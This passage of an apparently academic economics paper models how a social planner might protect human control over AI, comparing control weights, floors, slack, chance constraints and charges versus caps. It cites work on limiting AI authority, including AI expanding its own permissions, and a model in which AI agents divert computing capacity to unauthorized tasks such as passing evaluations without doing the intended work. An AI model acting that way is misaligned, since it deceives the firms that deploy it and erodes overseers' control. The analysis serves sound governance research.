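Smith proposes that people may ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal, meaning it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need such an explanation, but picking a poisonous pill at random would not, however many pills there are. On this view, a planner should not ignore the possibility that competition will lead firms to drop human oversight, because that would need no special explanation.

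This solves the problem of splitting outcomes, but it lets the planner ignore too much risk when small risks accumulate. In Smith's system, an event that can happen in several ways is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. If each of 100,000 AI uses could end human control only through some freak accident, the planner could ignore their combined risk. Yet if each use had an independent 0.01% chance of ending control, the probability of losing it would be above 99.99%. Smith aims to show that decision theory can accommodate absolute priorities, and does not himself defend them.

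Tarsney tries to justify the threshold using stochastic dominance, the principle that you should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, a man with tickets to a game is unsure whether he promised to help a friend paint her house. If keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one infinitely bad, he should help when the probability that he promised is at least 50%. Tarsney presents this as a minimum requirement and accepts that it is too lax for serious matters, such as punishing the innocent.

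Dominance is even less strict for a planner who sees losing control as infinitely bad but keeping it as normal. It then rules out a profitable use of AI only if that use is certain to end human control. Any other profitable use offers some chance of a better outcome than people would have without AI.

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility. This works if the total value of the lesser good has a ceiling, because a finite weight on the more important good can then be large enough that no amount of the lesser good offsets its loss. In the worked example, the utility of consumption has a ceiling because γ = 2. With ω = 100, no amount of consumption makes up for a sure loss of more than one percentage point of control. Small risks remain acceptable, since doubling today's consumption adds 0.5 to utility and therefore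 justifies up to a 0.5% chance of losing all control.

Martin Smith objects to ceilings in a different case, where no number of headaches can outweigh one death. If the total harm of headaches has a ceiling, the millionth person's headache counts for less than the first person's. This objection is weaker against the planner's ceiling, which applies to what each person gains from her own consumption and treats everyone alike. The ceiling approach is the best of the replies for a growth model, but it abandons strict priority, because the planner can accept losses smaller than one percentage point in exchange for consumption. Lee-Stronach adds that the approach needs a principled way to decide whether to judge actions one at a time or in sequence.

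### Priority up to a sufficient level

A weaker version gives control priority only until it reaches a floor, h_min. The planner ranks plans first by the smaller of h and h_min, and then by consumption. With a floor of 80%, a plan with 79% control ranks below one with 80%, but plans with 80% and 100% tie, so the planner chooses between them by consumption. At φ = 5%, this floor allows about four and a half years of AI use.

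Rawls moved in a similar direction. His first principle originally called for the most extensive liberties that everyone could share. After criticism from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, he replaced this with a "fully adequate" set of liberties.

A floor makes the priority possible to satisfy, but control above the floor no longer matters. The planner would let control fall from 100% to 80% for a 1% rise in consumption. Adding ω·h to the second stage of the ranking corrects this. For example, with ω = 2 and no extinction risk, the planner would use no AI and keep control well above the floor.

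Below the 80% floor, control still has absolute priority over consumption. If control has fallen to 79%, the planner must restore it to 80%, however much consumption is lost. The objection from risk also still applies, because nearly every plan has some chance of taking control below 80%. The planner must choose how large a chance to accept and whether to count the risks separately or together.

### Priority with slack

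The other weaker version lets the planner give up control up to a small, fixed limit, called slack. The planner chooses the plan with the highest consumption among those whose level of control is within the slack of the maximum. In the worked example, a slack of one percentage point permits about 73 days of AI use at full speed, which raises consumption by 2%.

Computer scientists use this method in planning software. Kyle Wray, Shlomo Zilberstein and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib (2015) built it into Markov decision processes, which model repeated choices where each action affects the probabilities of what happens next. In their example, the driver of a semi-autonomous car wants to arrive quickly but also to avoid the effort of driving manually. The software finds the best achievable result for the first goal, removes actions that fall too far short of it, and then chooses among the remaining actions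 to best meet the second goal.

Small losses could add up over many steps, so the software limits the loss at each one. If β is the discount factor, the weight on the next step relative to the present one, the limit is

η = (1 − β) · slack.

A loss of η at every step then adds up to η + βη + β²η + …, which equals the slack. With β = 0.98, each step may use up 2% of the slack. The total discounted loss of control therefore stays within the slack, although losses in the distant future count for little in that total.

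Slack also lets the planner accept small risks while limiting their total, so the planner no longer has to reject a plan because of a one-in-a-trillion difference. In the example with 1,000 uses, a slack of one percentage point in average control permits 100 uses, as does a 1% limit on the total risk.

With slack, however, the planner's choice can depend on plans it rejects. Suppose the slack is one percentage point, and three plans leave people with 90%, 89.5% and 88.8% of their control, with consumption of 1, 2 and 3. The third plan is more than one point below the first, so the planner chooses the second. If the first plan becomes unavailable, the third is within one point of the best remaining plan, so the planner switches to it and people keep less control.

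Measuring the slack afresh each year creates a related problem, because small losses can accumulate. Suppose people never regain lost control and the planner gives up 1% of what remains every year. After 50 years, people have only 61% of their original control, even though no year's loss exceeded the slack. To prevent this, the planner has to measure the slack from a fixed starting level. A slack of one percentage point then permits the same plans as a floor of 99%.

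## Control as a hard constraint

Under a hard constraint, the planner cares only about consumption and survival but cannot choose any plan in which the control share ever falls below the floor, h_min.

A planner who must keep human control at or above a floor makes the same choice as one who gives control priority up to that level, as long as some plan meets the floor. If no plan does, the constrained planner has no permitted plan, while the planner with the priority rule picks the plan that comes closest to the floor.

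### The best plan under a floor

Suppose first that AI cannot kill anyone and that people never regain the control they lose. The planner maximizes 7 − exp(−gT), provided that exp(−φT) is at least h_min. More AI always raises consumption, so the planner runs it until control reaches the floor. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln(1/h_min)/φ.

Neither the growth rate g nor the risk aversion γ appears in this formula. Faster growth makes people richer by the time AI stops but doesn't change the date. Consumption on that date is h_min raised to the power −g/φ, which is 1/h_min² in the worked example because g is twice φ.

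If AI also carries Jones's extinction hazard of 1% a year, a planner with γ = 2 would stop after about 4.5 years even without a floor. The planner therefore stops at whichever limit comes first:

| Floor h_min | Years of AI use without extinction risk | Consumption without extinction risk (today = 1) | Years of AI use with a 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
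| 0.5 | 13.9 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 27.7 | 16 | 4.5 |

With the extinction hazard, a floor of 0.5 on control makes no difference, because the planner stops deployment to avoid extinction while people still have 80% of their control. If safety research then removed the hazard, people would end up with less control, because the planner would run AI for another nine years and let control fall to 50%.

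As under the priority rule, the planner gives no weight to control above the floor. So it still runs AI in the last of the 13.9 years, even though utility rises by only 0.03 that year and people lose 2.6 percentage points of control.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that economies with advanced AI should replace optimization with satisficing, which means aiming for enough rather than as much as possible. A planner who considered double today's consumption enough would stop after 6.9 years, with 71% of control left.

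### A lasting speed limit

If people can regain control, AI does not have to stop at the floor. It only has to run slowly enough that people regain control as fast as they lose it. Setting dh/dt to zero at h = h_min in the equation of motion gives the highest deployment speed that keeps control at the floor:

a = r(1 − h_min)/(φ·h_min).

With r = 2%, φ = 5% and a floor of 0.5, this speed is 0.4. People then lose and regain one percentage point of control a year, and consumption grows by 4% a year instead of 10%. With a floor of 0.8, the speed is only 0.1 and consumption grows by 1% a year. A floor below 0.29 never limits deployment, because control settles at 0.29 even with AI at full speed.

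The best plan is to run AI at full speed until control reaches the floor and then slow down to the speed limit. With a floor of 0.5, control reaches it after about 17 years, when consumption is 5.6 times today's level. To see why the planner does not start more slowly, rearrange the equation of motion to find the total AI use up to any date:

total use = (1/φ) · [ ln(1/h) + r · ∫ (1 − h)/h dt ].

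The first term is larger when control is lower at that date, and the integral is larger when control was lower before it. Reaching the floor as early as possible therefore permits the most AI use by every later date. Without extinction risk, this holds for any discount rate and any γ. Control then stays at the floor for every later generation, not only in emergencies.

The speed limit is proportional to the recovery rate, so it halves to 0.2 if r is 1%. If recovery stops altogether below some threshold and the floor is set exactly there, a slight overshoot would reduce the speed limit from 0.4 to zero.

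Governments cannot set the deployment speed directly, but they could cap something AI needs, such as computing power. O'Neill and colleagues favor resource caps because people tend to respond to efficiency gains by using more of a technology. Governments would have to tighten a cap on computing power as AI did more with each chip, or deployment would gradually exceed the speed limit.

### The viability kernel

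A society can be above the floor today and already be certain to fall below it. The viability kernel, an idea from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, is the set of starting points from which a society can respect a constraint forever. If people can halt AI at once, and control stops falling when they do, every starting point at or above the floor belongs to the kernel.

Control might keep falling after a halt, for example because offices have already dismissed the staff who could take decisions back. Suppose it falls at the same rate for another five years and doesn't recover. To respect a floor of 0.5, people must stop AI after 8.9 years, when control is still 0.64. Consumption is then 2.4 times today's level instead of four times. A government that waited until control reached 0.5 would end up with 0.39.

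With a floor of 0.8, the same delay rules out AI completely, because even a short trial at full speed would start a five-year decline to 0.78. In reality, a short trial would probably do less damage, so a modeler who wants to study small experiments should let the delay depend on how much AI people have used.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a theoretical paper on what makes something an agent, defines the kernel for systems with a finite number of states. The calculation starts with all the states that respect the constraint, then removes every state from which no available action is sure to keep the system in the set. Each removal can leave other states without a safe next step, so the calculation repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states form the kernel. If none remain, no policy can respect the constraint forever.

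For example, suppose control must stay at or above 50%, and it falls by ten percentage points in each year that AI runs and by ten more in the year after a halt. A society at 50% with AI running will fall to 40% whatever it does, so the calculation removes that state. A society at 60% can still halt AI and settle at 50%. The kernel therefore includes 60% and above with AI running, and 50% and above with AI off.

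Tsiokos's definition requires every possible next state to be safe, however unlikely. In the earlier example of uneven erosion, a political crisis with a 2% yearly probability could leave people with 48% of their control after one year of AI use. If the floor were 50%, the planner could not run AI for even a year.

### Tolerable windows

Climate researchers have long worked with limits of this kind. In *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues set guardrails that the climate must not cross. Some are physical thresholds, such as the point at which deep water would stop forming in the North Atlantic. Others are judgments about what people should have to bear. The researchers then work backwards to find the range of emissions that keeps the climate within all of them.

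If people can't regain control once it falls below some threshold, the floor on control should be safely above that threshold. A floor of 50% could also express the view that people should always make at least half of the decisions that matter, even if they could recover from a lower level.

According to the IPCC, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, tolerable windows require two value judgments: how much climate change people would accept and how much they would pay to limit it. For AI, the second judgment becomes a minimum level of growth. Suppose people insist on keeping half of their control and at least tripling their consumption. If control does not recover and there is no extinction risk, AI must run for at least 11 years to triple consumption and at most 13.9 years to preserve half of their control. If they insist on keeping 60% of their control, AI can run for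 at most 10.2 years, which is too short to triple consumption. They must then accept less control or less growth, and the model does not determine which.

### Limits on probability

Nobody knows φ, so the planner cannot be sure that a plan will respect the floor. A chance constraint requires only that the plan respect it with some minimum probability. In climate policy, for example, governments have spoken of a "likely" chance of keeping warming below two degrees, which researchers have interpreted as a 66% probability.

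Suppose φ is 5% with probability 0.95 and 20% with probability 0.05. The floor is 0.5, and people never regain control. If the planner must respect the floor with probability 0.9, it can ignore the faster rate and run AI for 13.9 years. If the required probability is 0.99, the plan must respect the floor at both rates, so AI can run for only 3.5 years. Consumption then reaches 1.4 times today's level instead of four times.

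The permitted period changes abruptly just above 95%, but a smoother distribution removes the jump. The last column below uses a lognormal distribution for φ, with a median of 5% and about a one-in-six chance of a rate above 10%.

| Required probability of respecting the floor | Years of AI use if φ is 5% or 20% | Years of AI use if φ varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 90% | 13.9 | 5.7 |
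| 95% | 13.9 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Under the smooth distribution, the permitted period still falls by more than half between 50% and 90%. A planner therefore needs to know the upper tail of φ, not only its most likely value.

A chance constraint also ignores how far control falls below the floor. If φ turns out to be 20%, people who run AI for 13.9 years keep 6% of their control. The planner counts this as a violation, just as it would if they had kept 49%.

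Held and Schreyer (2020), in *How to formulate climate targets under uncertainty and anticipated future learning*, find it hard to justify any particular probability. They see no reason why a slight increase in risk should matter far more at 34% than at 20% or 50%, although someone could reasonably think that complete safety differs in kind from a small risk. Complete safety is not available for the climate, because nobody can rule out very high climate sensitivity, the warming that a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. The same applies to control if nobody can rule out a very high φ.

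The exact probability might matter little in practice if costs do not change sharply around the limit. For the climate, the estimated costs are fairly small. *Efficient climate policies under technology and climate uncertainty* (Held, Kriegler and colleagues, 2009) uses a model of economic growth and estimates that respecting a probabilistic limit on warming costs 0.8% of gross world product, including 0.3% due to uncertainty. But in the example with two values of φ, raising the probability from 90% to 99% cuts final consumption by 65%, so the choice of probability matters a great deal there.

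### Learning after deployment has begun

People can learn about φ by using AI and observing how their control changes. After 3.5 years at full speed, they would have 84% of their control if φ is 5% and only 50% if φ is 20%. If they could tell these outcomes apart, the 99% limit would cause them very little loss. They would use AI for up to 3.5 years, learn which rate applied, and continue to 13.9 years if φ was 5%.

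Learning might take much longer than that. Held and Schreyer cite an estimate that observations will reduce uncertainty about climate sensitivity by 20 to 40% over the next one to four decades, even though scientists can measure temperature well. Human control is harder to measure than temperature, and estimates of it depend on contested weights.

Suppose people learn the true φ only after five years, when AI may already have been running at full speed, and that the planner accepts a 10% risk of breaking the floor. The planner has to decide whose knowledge this limit refers to. Held and Schreyer examine three possibilities, which have very different effects here:

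| The 10% limit applies to | AI use before the news | If φ is 5% | If φ is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people will know after the news | 3.5 years | AI runs for 13.9 years in total | AI stops with control at 50% |
| What people know at the start | 5 years | AI runs for 13.9 years in total | AI may run forever |
| What people know at each moment | 5 years | AI runs for 13.9 years in total | Control is already 37% |

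If the limit must hold given what the planner later learns, the planner must be able to meet the floor whatever the news is. Very unlikely news can then determine the whole plan. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of learning that φ is 100% would reduce AI use before the news to about eight months.

If the limit applies only to the risk as judged at the start, the planner may keep running AI even after learning that this will destroy human control, because the original 5% risk was acceptable. Held and Schreyer reject this approach because it would let people excuse a disaster by pointing to the good news they might have received.

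Held and Schreyer therefore propose applying the limit at each moment to what is known then, while anticipating that later decisions will follow the same rule. This can avoid extreme caution at the start, but in the example it lets people push control below the floor before they have learned more. They would then have the planner minimize the probability of a violation. That doesn't help once control is at 37% and cannot recover, because a violation is certain whatever the planner does. If consumption breaks the tie, the planner would run AI forever. A modeler can prevent this by having the planner minimize how far control falls below the floor, in which case the planner stops AI with control at 37%.

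Free information can also lower the planner's average utility. Suppose people could learn φ before using any AI. With a limit of 90% and no information, the planner runs AI for 13.9 years and gets a utility of 6.75. With information, it still runs AI for 13.9 years if φ is 5% but stops after 3.5 years if φ is 20%, so average utility falls to 6.73. Held and Schreyer report that Schmidt and colleagues had rejected probabilistic climate limits because of such problems, but they reply that information also makes a violation less likely. Here it reduces the probability of a violation from 5% to zero, so a planner who ranks the floor above consumption has no reason to refuse the information.

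Schmidt and colleagues instead proposed cost-risk analysis, in which the planner assigns a penalty to breaking the limit. In the example, the planner subtracts a fixed penalty from each year's utility if control falls below 50%. Extending AI use from 3.5 to 13.9 years adds 0.46 to utility and creates a 5% risk of the penalty, so the planner extends it unless the penalty is above 9.1. A year of life today is worth 6, so a planner who stops after 3.5 years must regard life with control below 50% as worse than death. Few people who support a 99% limit would say that, and they might prefer a penalty that increases with the amount of control lost.

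With a penalty for breaking the floor, information never makes the planner worse off, because the planner can always ignore it. But the floor is then no longer a hard constraint. If the penalty is below 0.26, the planner deliberately breaks the floor and runs AI forever.

### Safe minimum standards

Conservation economists use a limit, called a safe minimum standard, that can be lifted when its cost becomes too high. Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup introduced it in 1952, and Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, applied it to species whose future value nobody can predict. Under this standard, society should avoid a species' extinction unless the social cost is unacceptably large. Bishop regarded deciding what cost is too large as a question of how to distribute benefits between generations.

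When the standard is applied to human control, people give up the utility that further growth would bring. With γ = 2 and no recovery, running AI forever would raise utility to nearly 7. A floor of 0.5 stops AI when utility reaches 6.75, a loss of about 0.25, and a floor of 0.8 stops it at 6.36, a loss of about 0.64. If society refused to give up more than 0.5 in utility, it would keep the floor of 0.5 and abandon the stricter one. No floor can cause a loss of more than 1, because growth cannot add more than that to today's utility.

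Under log utility, the loss from halting AI grows without limit. Each further year of AI adds 0.1 units of utility, so a society that stops at the floor gives up 5 units compared with one that continues for another 50 years. This makes Bishop's question about generations difficult, because people far in the future would lose most from the halt but would also inherit the control it preserved.

Bishop based the safe minimum standard on a game in which society plays against nature and chooses the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, later showed that this argument fails. Under this rule, society should preserve the species in one version of the game but let it die out in another, equally plausible version.

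The same thing can happen with human control. If the uncertainty is about whether AI systems will one day govern badly, the worst result of continuing with AI is a bad government that people cannot replace, so society should stop. If the uncertainty is instead about whether a pandemic will strike that only more advanced AI could end, the worst result of stopping is the pandemic, so society should continue. Society cannot settle the matter by looking only at the worst case when either choice could end in disaster.

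A society can also consider the cost before it sets the limit. Held and Schreyer note that the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which proposed the two-degree limit in 1995, called it reasonable only because it would not impose excessive costs on the world economy. The case for deciding in advance is stronger when the limit protects human control. If people wait until control has fallen close to the limit, AI systems may be preparing the cost estimates, and fewer people may be able to check them.

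### Limits on AI authority

A single floor on h makes all decisions interchangeable once they have weights. People could hand control of the army to AI and still meet the floor by keeping control of enough building permits. An alternative is to prohibit AI from holding certain kinds of authority, whatever the value of h.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose limits of this kind. They first define the control mass of a person, institution or AI system as

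control mass = decision rate × average impact × reach × final share.

Reach is the number of places where the decisions take effect. The final share is the fraction of decisions that change something and that nobody outside can reverse in practice. Suppose an AI system screens payments for fraud in ten banks. It makes 2,000 decisions a day with an impact of 1 each, and 20% of them get no effective review. Its control mass is 2,000 × 1 × 10 × 0.2, or 4,000. A regulator that makes one final decision a day with an impact of 6,000 has a control mass of 6,000.

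Shu and Wei consider a society human-governed as long as a human institution has the largest control mass. This condition is much weaker than requiring a minimum human share of control. If one ministry has a control mass of 1,001 and a hundred AI systems have 1,000 each, the society still counts as human-governed, though people have only about 1% of the total.

They propose three limits:

1. AI may not make irreversible decisions, such as using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure or issuing binding court judgments.
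2. AI may not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, large computing centers or capital accounts.
3. AI's authority to expand its own abilities and permissions may grow only at a small fixed rate, unless outsiders approve more.

Under their stabilization theorem, if all three limits hold at all times, every AI system's control mass stays below that of the leading human institution. They value this result because it does not require proof that AI always behaves correctly.

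The theorem adds little to its assumptions. For irreversible decisions, the first limit sets AI's final share to zero, so AI's control mass there is zero by definition and any human institution with some authority has more. The proof covers only such "sovereignty-relevant" areas, although the theorem is stated for control mass as a whole.

Outside those areas, AI's control mass can keep growing. In Shu and Wei's equations, the number of AI decisions rises every period as long as computing power can support it. Suppose the banks expand their fraud screening by 500 decisions a day each year. The AI system's control mass then rises by 1,000 a year and overtakes the regulator's in the third year. The system breaks none of the three limits, because the banks approved the expansion and can reverse a blocked payment if someone notices the mistake.

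The third limit also restricts how fast AI's authority grows, but not how far. If a regulator permits growth of 0.02 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, AI can go from no authority over its own expansion to full authority in 50 years.

The proof also assumes that human institutions use the authority reserved for them. A ministry that signed every military order an AI system drafted would formally satisfy the first limit, although Shu and Wei warn against relying on such approvals.

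Even so, prohibitions of this kind could usefully supplement a floor. Suppose irreversible decisions account for 30% of the total weight and people really do keep all of them. Only the other 70% can erode, so

h = 0.3 + 0.7·exp(−φT).

At φ = 5%, control reaches a floor of 0.5 after 25 years instead of 13.9. A floor of 0.3 would never stop AI use. People would then have lost all control over everyday decisions but could still decide on war, court judgments and infrastructure.

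This calculation assumes that the limits remain in force, and Shu and Wei explain why they might not. Competition creates pressure to reduce human review, staff and software adapt to AI until going back becomes expensive, and AI systems improve with use, so they are given more work. An organization might first let AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk tasks, then handle exceptions and finally obtain its own access permissions. Each step brings a clear benefit, while the loss of control is spread across society. If regulators exempted 2% of the remaining protected decisions each year, AI would be making a third of the originally protected decisions after 20 years.

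## How the three approaches change optimal deployment

In the worked example, a floor of 0.5 on human control and a control weight of 1 lead to the same plan, in which AI runs for 13.9 years and people keep half of their control. The two approaches lead to different plans once growth, the erosion of control, risk aversion or the danger of extinction changes.

### The price hidden in a floor

Every floor on human control has a shadow price, which is the welfare the planner would gain by lowering the floor by one unit. Without recovery or extinction risk, a planner who stops at the floor h_min reaches a consumption utility of 7 − h_min². Lowering the floor from 50% to 49% raises this utility from 6.75 to 6.76. That is a gain of 0.01 for one percentage point of control, so the shadow price is 1 per full unit. A planner with a control weight of 1 loses the same 0.01 by giving up that percentage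 point, so both planners stop at the same moment.

In general, the shadow price of a floor h_min is 2 · h_min, so a floor of 80% leads to the same plan as a weight of 1.6, and a floor of 25% to the same plan as a weight of 0.5. A floor of 80% implies that people would give up 62% of today's consumption to have full control instead of none. A government can test a proposed floor by asking whether people would accept the trade it implies.

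A floor of 100% corresponds to a weight of 2, and every higher weight also rules out AI. This cutoff equals g/φ, so it rises as control erodes more slowly. If control eroded by only 0.1% a year, ruling out AI would take a weight of 100, and at 0.01% it would take 1,000. A planner who gives control strict priority refuses AI however slowly control erodes. No finite weight does that, so strict priority is the limit as the weight grows without bound.

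Under log utility, AI use eventually becomes worthwhile unless the weight is infinite. A larger finite weight only delays that date, from about 99 years away at a weight of 10 to 1,000 years away at a weight of 100.

### One change at a time

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from γ = 2, g = 10%, φ = 5%, no recovery and no extinction risk. The middle columns give the optimal number of years to use AI at full speed.

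| Assumption changed | Control weight of 1 | Floor of 0.5 | Strict priority | Shadow price of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0 | 1 |
| AI growth of 20% | 9.2 | 13.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Log utility | No limit | 13.9 | 0 | 4 |
| Erosion of 8% | 11.2 | 8.7 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Erosion of 5% or 20% | 14.4 | 13.9 or 3.5 | 0 | Varies |
| Extinction hazard of 1% | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

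When the erosion rate is known, the floor's shadow price, shown in the last column, explains the differences. If it is below 1, giving up the last bit of control above the floor gains less than a planner with a weight of 1 thinks that control is worth, so that planner stops before reaching the floor. If it is above 1, that planner continues past the floor.

At 20% growth, continuing from 9.2 to 13.9 years would raise consumption from 6.3 to 16 times today's level but add only about 0.09 to utility, while people would lose another 13 percentage points of control. The planner with the floor still continues. At γ = 3, the value of extra consumption falls even faster, and the planner with the weight stops after 4.6 years.

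Under log utility, the yearly gain from AI stays at 0.1, while the loss from eroding control is 0.05 in the first year and smaller after that. A planner who gives control a weight of 1 therefore never stops deploying AI. Under the floor on control, deployment still ends after 13.9 years.

For the same reason, rich and poor people would choose the same length of deployment under a control floor but not under a control weight. Jones points out that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble on AI because they gain more from growth. With γ = 2 and a control weight of 1, someone with half the average consumption would want to run AI for 27.7 years, while someone with twice the average would not want to run it at all. With a control floor of 0.5, both would want to run it for 13.9 years.

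If control erodes faster, at 8% a year, it reaches the floor after 8.7 years, when consumption is only 2.4 times today's level. People at that level still gain a good deal from growth, so the planner with the weight keeps deploying AI until people retain 41% of their control.

The row with two erosion rates uses the earlier case, with a 95% chance that the rate is 5%, a 5% chance that it is 20%, and no learning over time. The floor's two figures are for required probabilities of 90% and 99%. The weight gives 14.4 years, slightly longer than if the planner were sure of the lower rate, because if erosion is fast, people have only about 6% of their control left by then and would lose very little more in another year. Replacing the two rates with their average of 5.75% would miss this effect and give 13.0 years.

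Some of these differences affect welfare much less than they affect the date. Suppose people give control a weight of 1, but the government imposes a floor of 0.5. The mistake lowers their utility by only 0.002 at 8% erosion, and by about 0.035 at 20% growth. Under log utility, the loss grows by almost 0.1 with every further year that AI stays off.

The opposite mistake can be worse. If people can never recover control once it falls below 50%, a planner who uses the weight at 8% erosion lets control fall that far to gain the same 0.002.

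### Adding the danger of extinction

With an extinction hazard of 1% a year, Jones's planner stops deploying AI while people still have about 80% of their control. Requiring that they keep at least 50% therefore doesn't change the decision, and the constraint has a shadow price of zero. If the planner instead places a weight of 1 on control, it deploys no AI.

A planner with a floor obeys whichever limit comes first, while a planner with a weight adds the expected loss from extinction to the loss of control. Each loss is smaller than the first year's gain from growth, but together they exceed it.

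Modelers who prefer a floor because it seems stricter should therefore check whether it limits deployment at all. With the 1% hazard, only a floor above 80% does. Even a 100% floor has a shadow price of just 0.8, compared with 2 without the hazard, because a planner worried about extinction gives up little by stopping deployment.

### How much AI and how fast

All the figures in the table are totals, as in Jones's simple model. A real government would also have to choose a speed.

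If people never regain lost control and nobody learns anything in the meantime, slowing down does not protect control. Running AI at half speed for 27.7 years has the same result as running it at full speed for 13.9 years, except that both the loss of control and the gains come later. With a control weight of 1 and a discount rate of 2%, running at half speed gives up about 7% of the total benefit of using AI.

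Slowness has value of its own in some other cases, such as when people can recover lost control. Suppose they regain 2% of lost control each year. After the same total amount of AI use, they have 60% of their control if AI ran at half speed and 56% if it ran at full speed. However, a society that ran AI at full speed and then stopped would have recovered to 66% by the time the slower society finished. Going slowly keeps control from falling as far, which matters if there is a floor or a point of no return, but it does not leave people with more control in the end.

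Running AI more slowly also helps if erosion of control rises more than proportionally with speed. For example, courts might cope with a few new AI systems a year but lose track of dozens. If erosion were proportional to the square of the speed, running AI at half speed for 27.7 years would leave people with 71% of their control instead of 50%, at the same level of consumption. Nobody has measured whether erosion behaves this way.

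In a third case, progress takes time but does not require using AI. Suppose research will halve the erosion rate to 2.5% in ten years, whatever society does in the meantime. A planner with a weight of 1 can wait for the lower rate, or start at full speed now and benefit from it later. At a discount rate of 2%, waiting produces about 17% more benefit than starting now. At 5%, it produces about 10% less, because the years without growth count for more.

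The planner who waits runs AI for 18.5 years once it starts, and people keep 63% of their control, while the planner who starts now runs it for 21.8 years and leaves them with 45%. Jones similarly argues that it may be best to delay AI until extinction risk can be lowered, but that the ordinary stopping rule applies again once the risk cannot be lowered any further.

### Why firms delegate too much

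A planner's optimal total delegation has little effect if firms decide how much to delegate. Suppose seven groups of owners each run their own AI. Each group receives all the growth from its own AI, but the loss of control falls equally on all seven, so each behaves as if the control weight were 1/7 instead of 1. They run AI for 52.8 years and leave everyone with 7% of their control, although all of them would prefer that everyone stop after 13.9 years.

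*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyzes the same structure for a different harm. In the model, firms replace workers with AI, and the displaced workers spend less. Each automated task reduces demand for the industry's products by ℓ, but the firm that automates it loses only ℓ/N, where N is the number of firms, and the other firms bear the rest.

In one example, seven firms compete and AI costs 30% as much as a worker. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although a rate of 35% would maximize their joint profits. The extra automation reduces both workers' wage income and owners' profits.

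The firms cannot solve this by promising restraint, because each one earns more by automating further, whatever its rivals do. A tax on profits does not help either, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation and so leaves the most profitable level unchanged. A charge on each automated task works if it equals the harm to the other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which in the example is 30% of a worker's wage per task. A similar charge on the seven groups of owners, equal to six-sevenths of the control lost, would bring them back to 13.9 years.

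The comparison with control is limited, because reducing competition could solve the problem of lost demand and leave the problem of lost control as bad as before. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a single firm has no reason to automate too much, because it bears the entire fall in demand. But a single firm that ran all of a country's AI would not bear its citizens' loss of control, and might even gain power from it.

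*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) comes closer to modeling a loss of control. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorized task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. Diversion across the economy raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. Each firm knows that its own agents divert capacity, but treats the probability of disaster as given.

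In a numerical illustration with one industry, firms install 1.0 units of AI capacity, while a planner would choose about 0.86. The shared risk of disaster and the effect on wages each account for part of this gap. When all firms install more AI, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable for the agents, so they divert more. No single firm takes this into account, because its own effect on wages is negligible.

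The harm in Pinter's model is lost output, not lost control, and the figures are illustrative. Still, the model suggests that requiring firms to check their AI more closely might not be enough, because wages rise again when all firms do so, which undoes part of the improvement. Moving money from AI capacity to checking can work better because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production.

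### A charge, a cap or a ban

The most direct way to apply a weight on control is to charge for delegating decisions to AI, with the charge equal to the value of the control lost. A floor on control suggests a cap on total delegation, and strict priority for control suggests a ban on every use that reduces it.

If the government knew all the costs and benefits, it could reach the same result with either a charge or a cap. Weitzman starts from this equivalence in *Prices vs. Quantities*, but adds in a footnote that without the usual assumptions about costs and benefits, there may be no price that leads to the desired quantity.

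In the worked example, each year of AI use adds 10% to consumption, however long AI has already run. A constant charge below 10% of consumption for each year of use would therefore never stop AI, and one above 10% would prevent it from starting. For AI to start and later stop, the charge has to rise over time. With γ = 2 and a control weight of 1, a charge equal to the harm starts at 5% of consumption and rises because people put a higher money value on control as they get richer. AI stops when the charge reaches 10%, after 13.9 years. Under log utility, the charge would also start at 5% but then fall, so AI would never stop.

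Uncertainty creates a more general difference. A charge fixes the cost of delegating and leaves the amount to firms, while a cap fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman derives the expected advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ = σ² · (B″ + C″) / (2 · C″²).

Here B is the benefit of the good that the government wants to protect, C is the cost of providing it, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about the marginal cost. B″ and C″ measure how fast the marginal benefit and the marginal cost change with the quantity. B″ is zero if every unit is worth the same, and strongly negative if the benefit of another unit drops suddenly. The charge is better when Δ is positive.

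For human control, B is the value of the control that people keep, and C is the growth they give up to keep it. With a constant control weight, each percentage point of control is worth the same, so B″ is zero and a charge does better than a cap. If control has a point of no return, the percentage point just below it is worth far more than the one just above it, and a cap does better. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster, or more than anyone can use.

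Suppose that, with a weight of 1, the government expects 50% control to be the best outcome. When it sets its policy, it does not know whether the marginal gain from AI at that level of control will be 20% larger or 20% smaller than expected. The table compares three policies, first without a point of no return and then with one at 45% control, where crossing it lowers utility by 0.1.

| Policy | Control if AI is more useful | Control if AI is less useful | Average welfare | Average welfare with a point of no return |
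|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge equal to the control weight | 40% | 60% | 7.26 | 7.21 |
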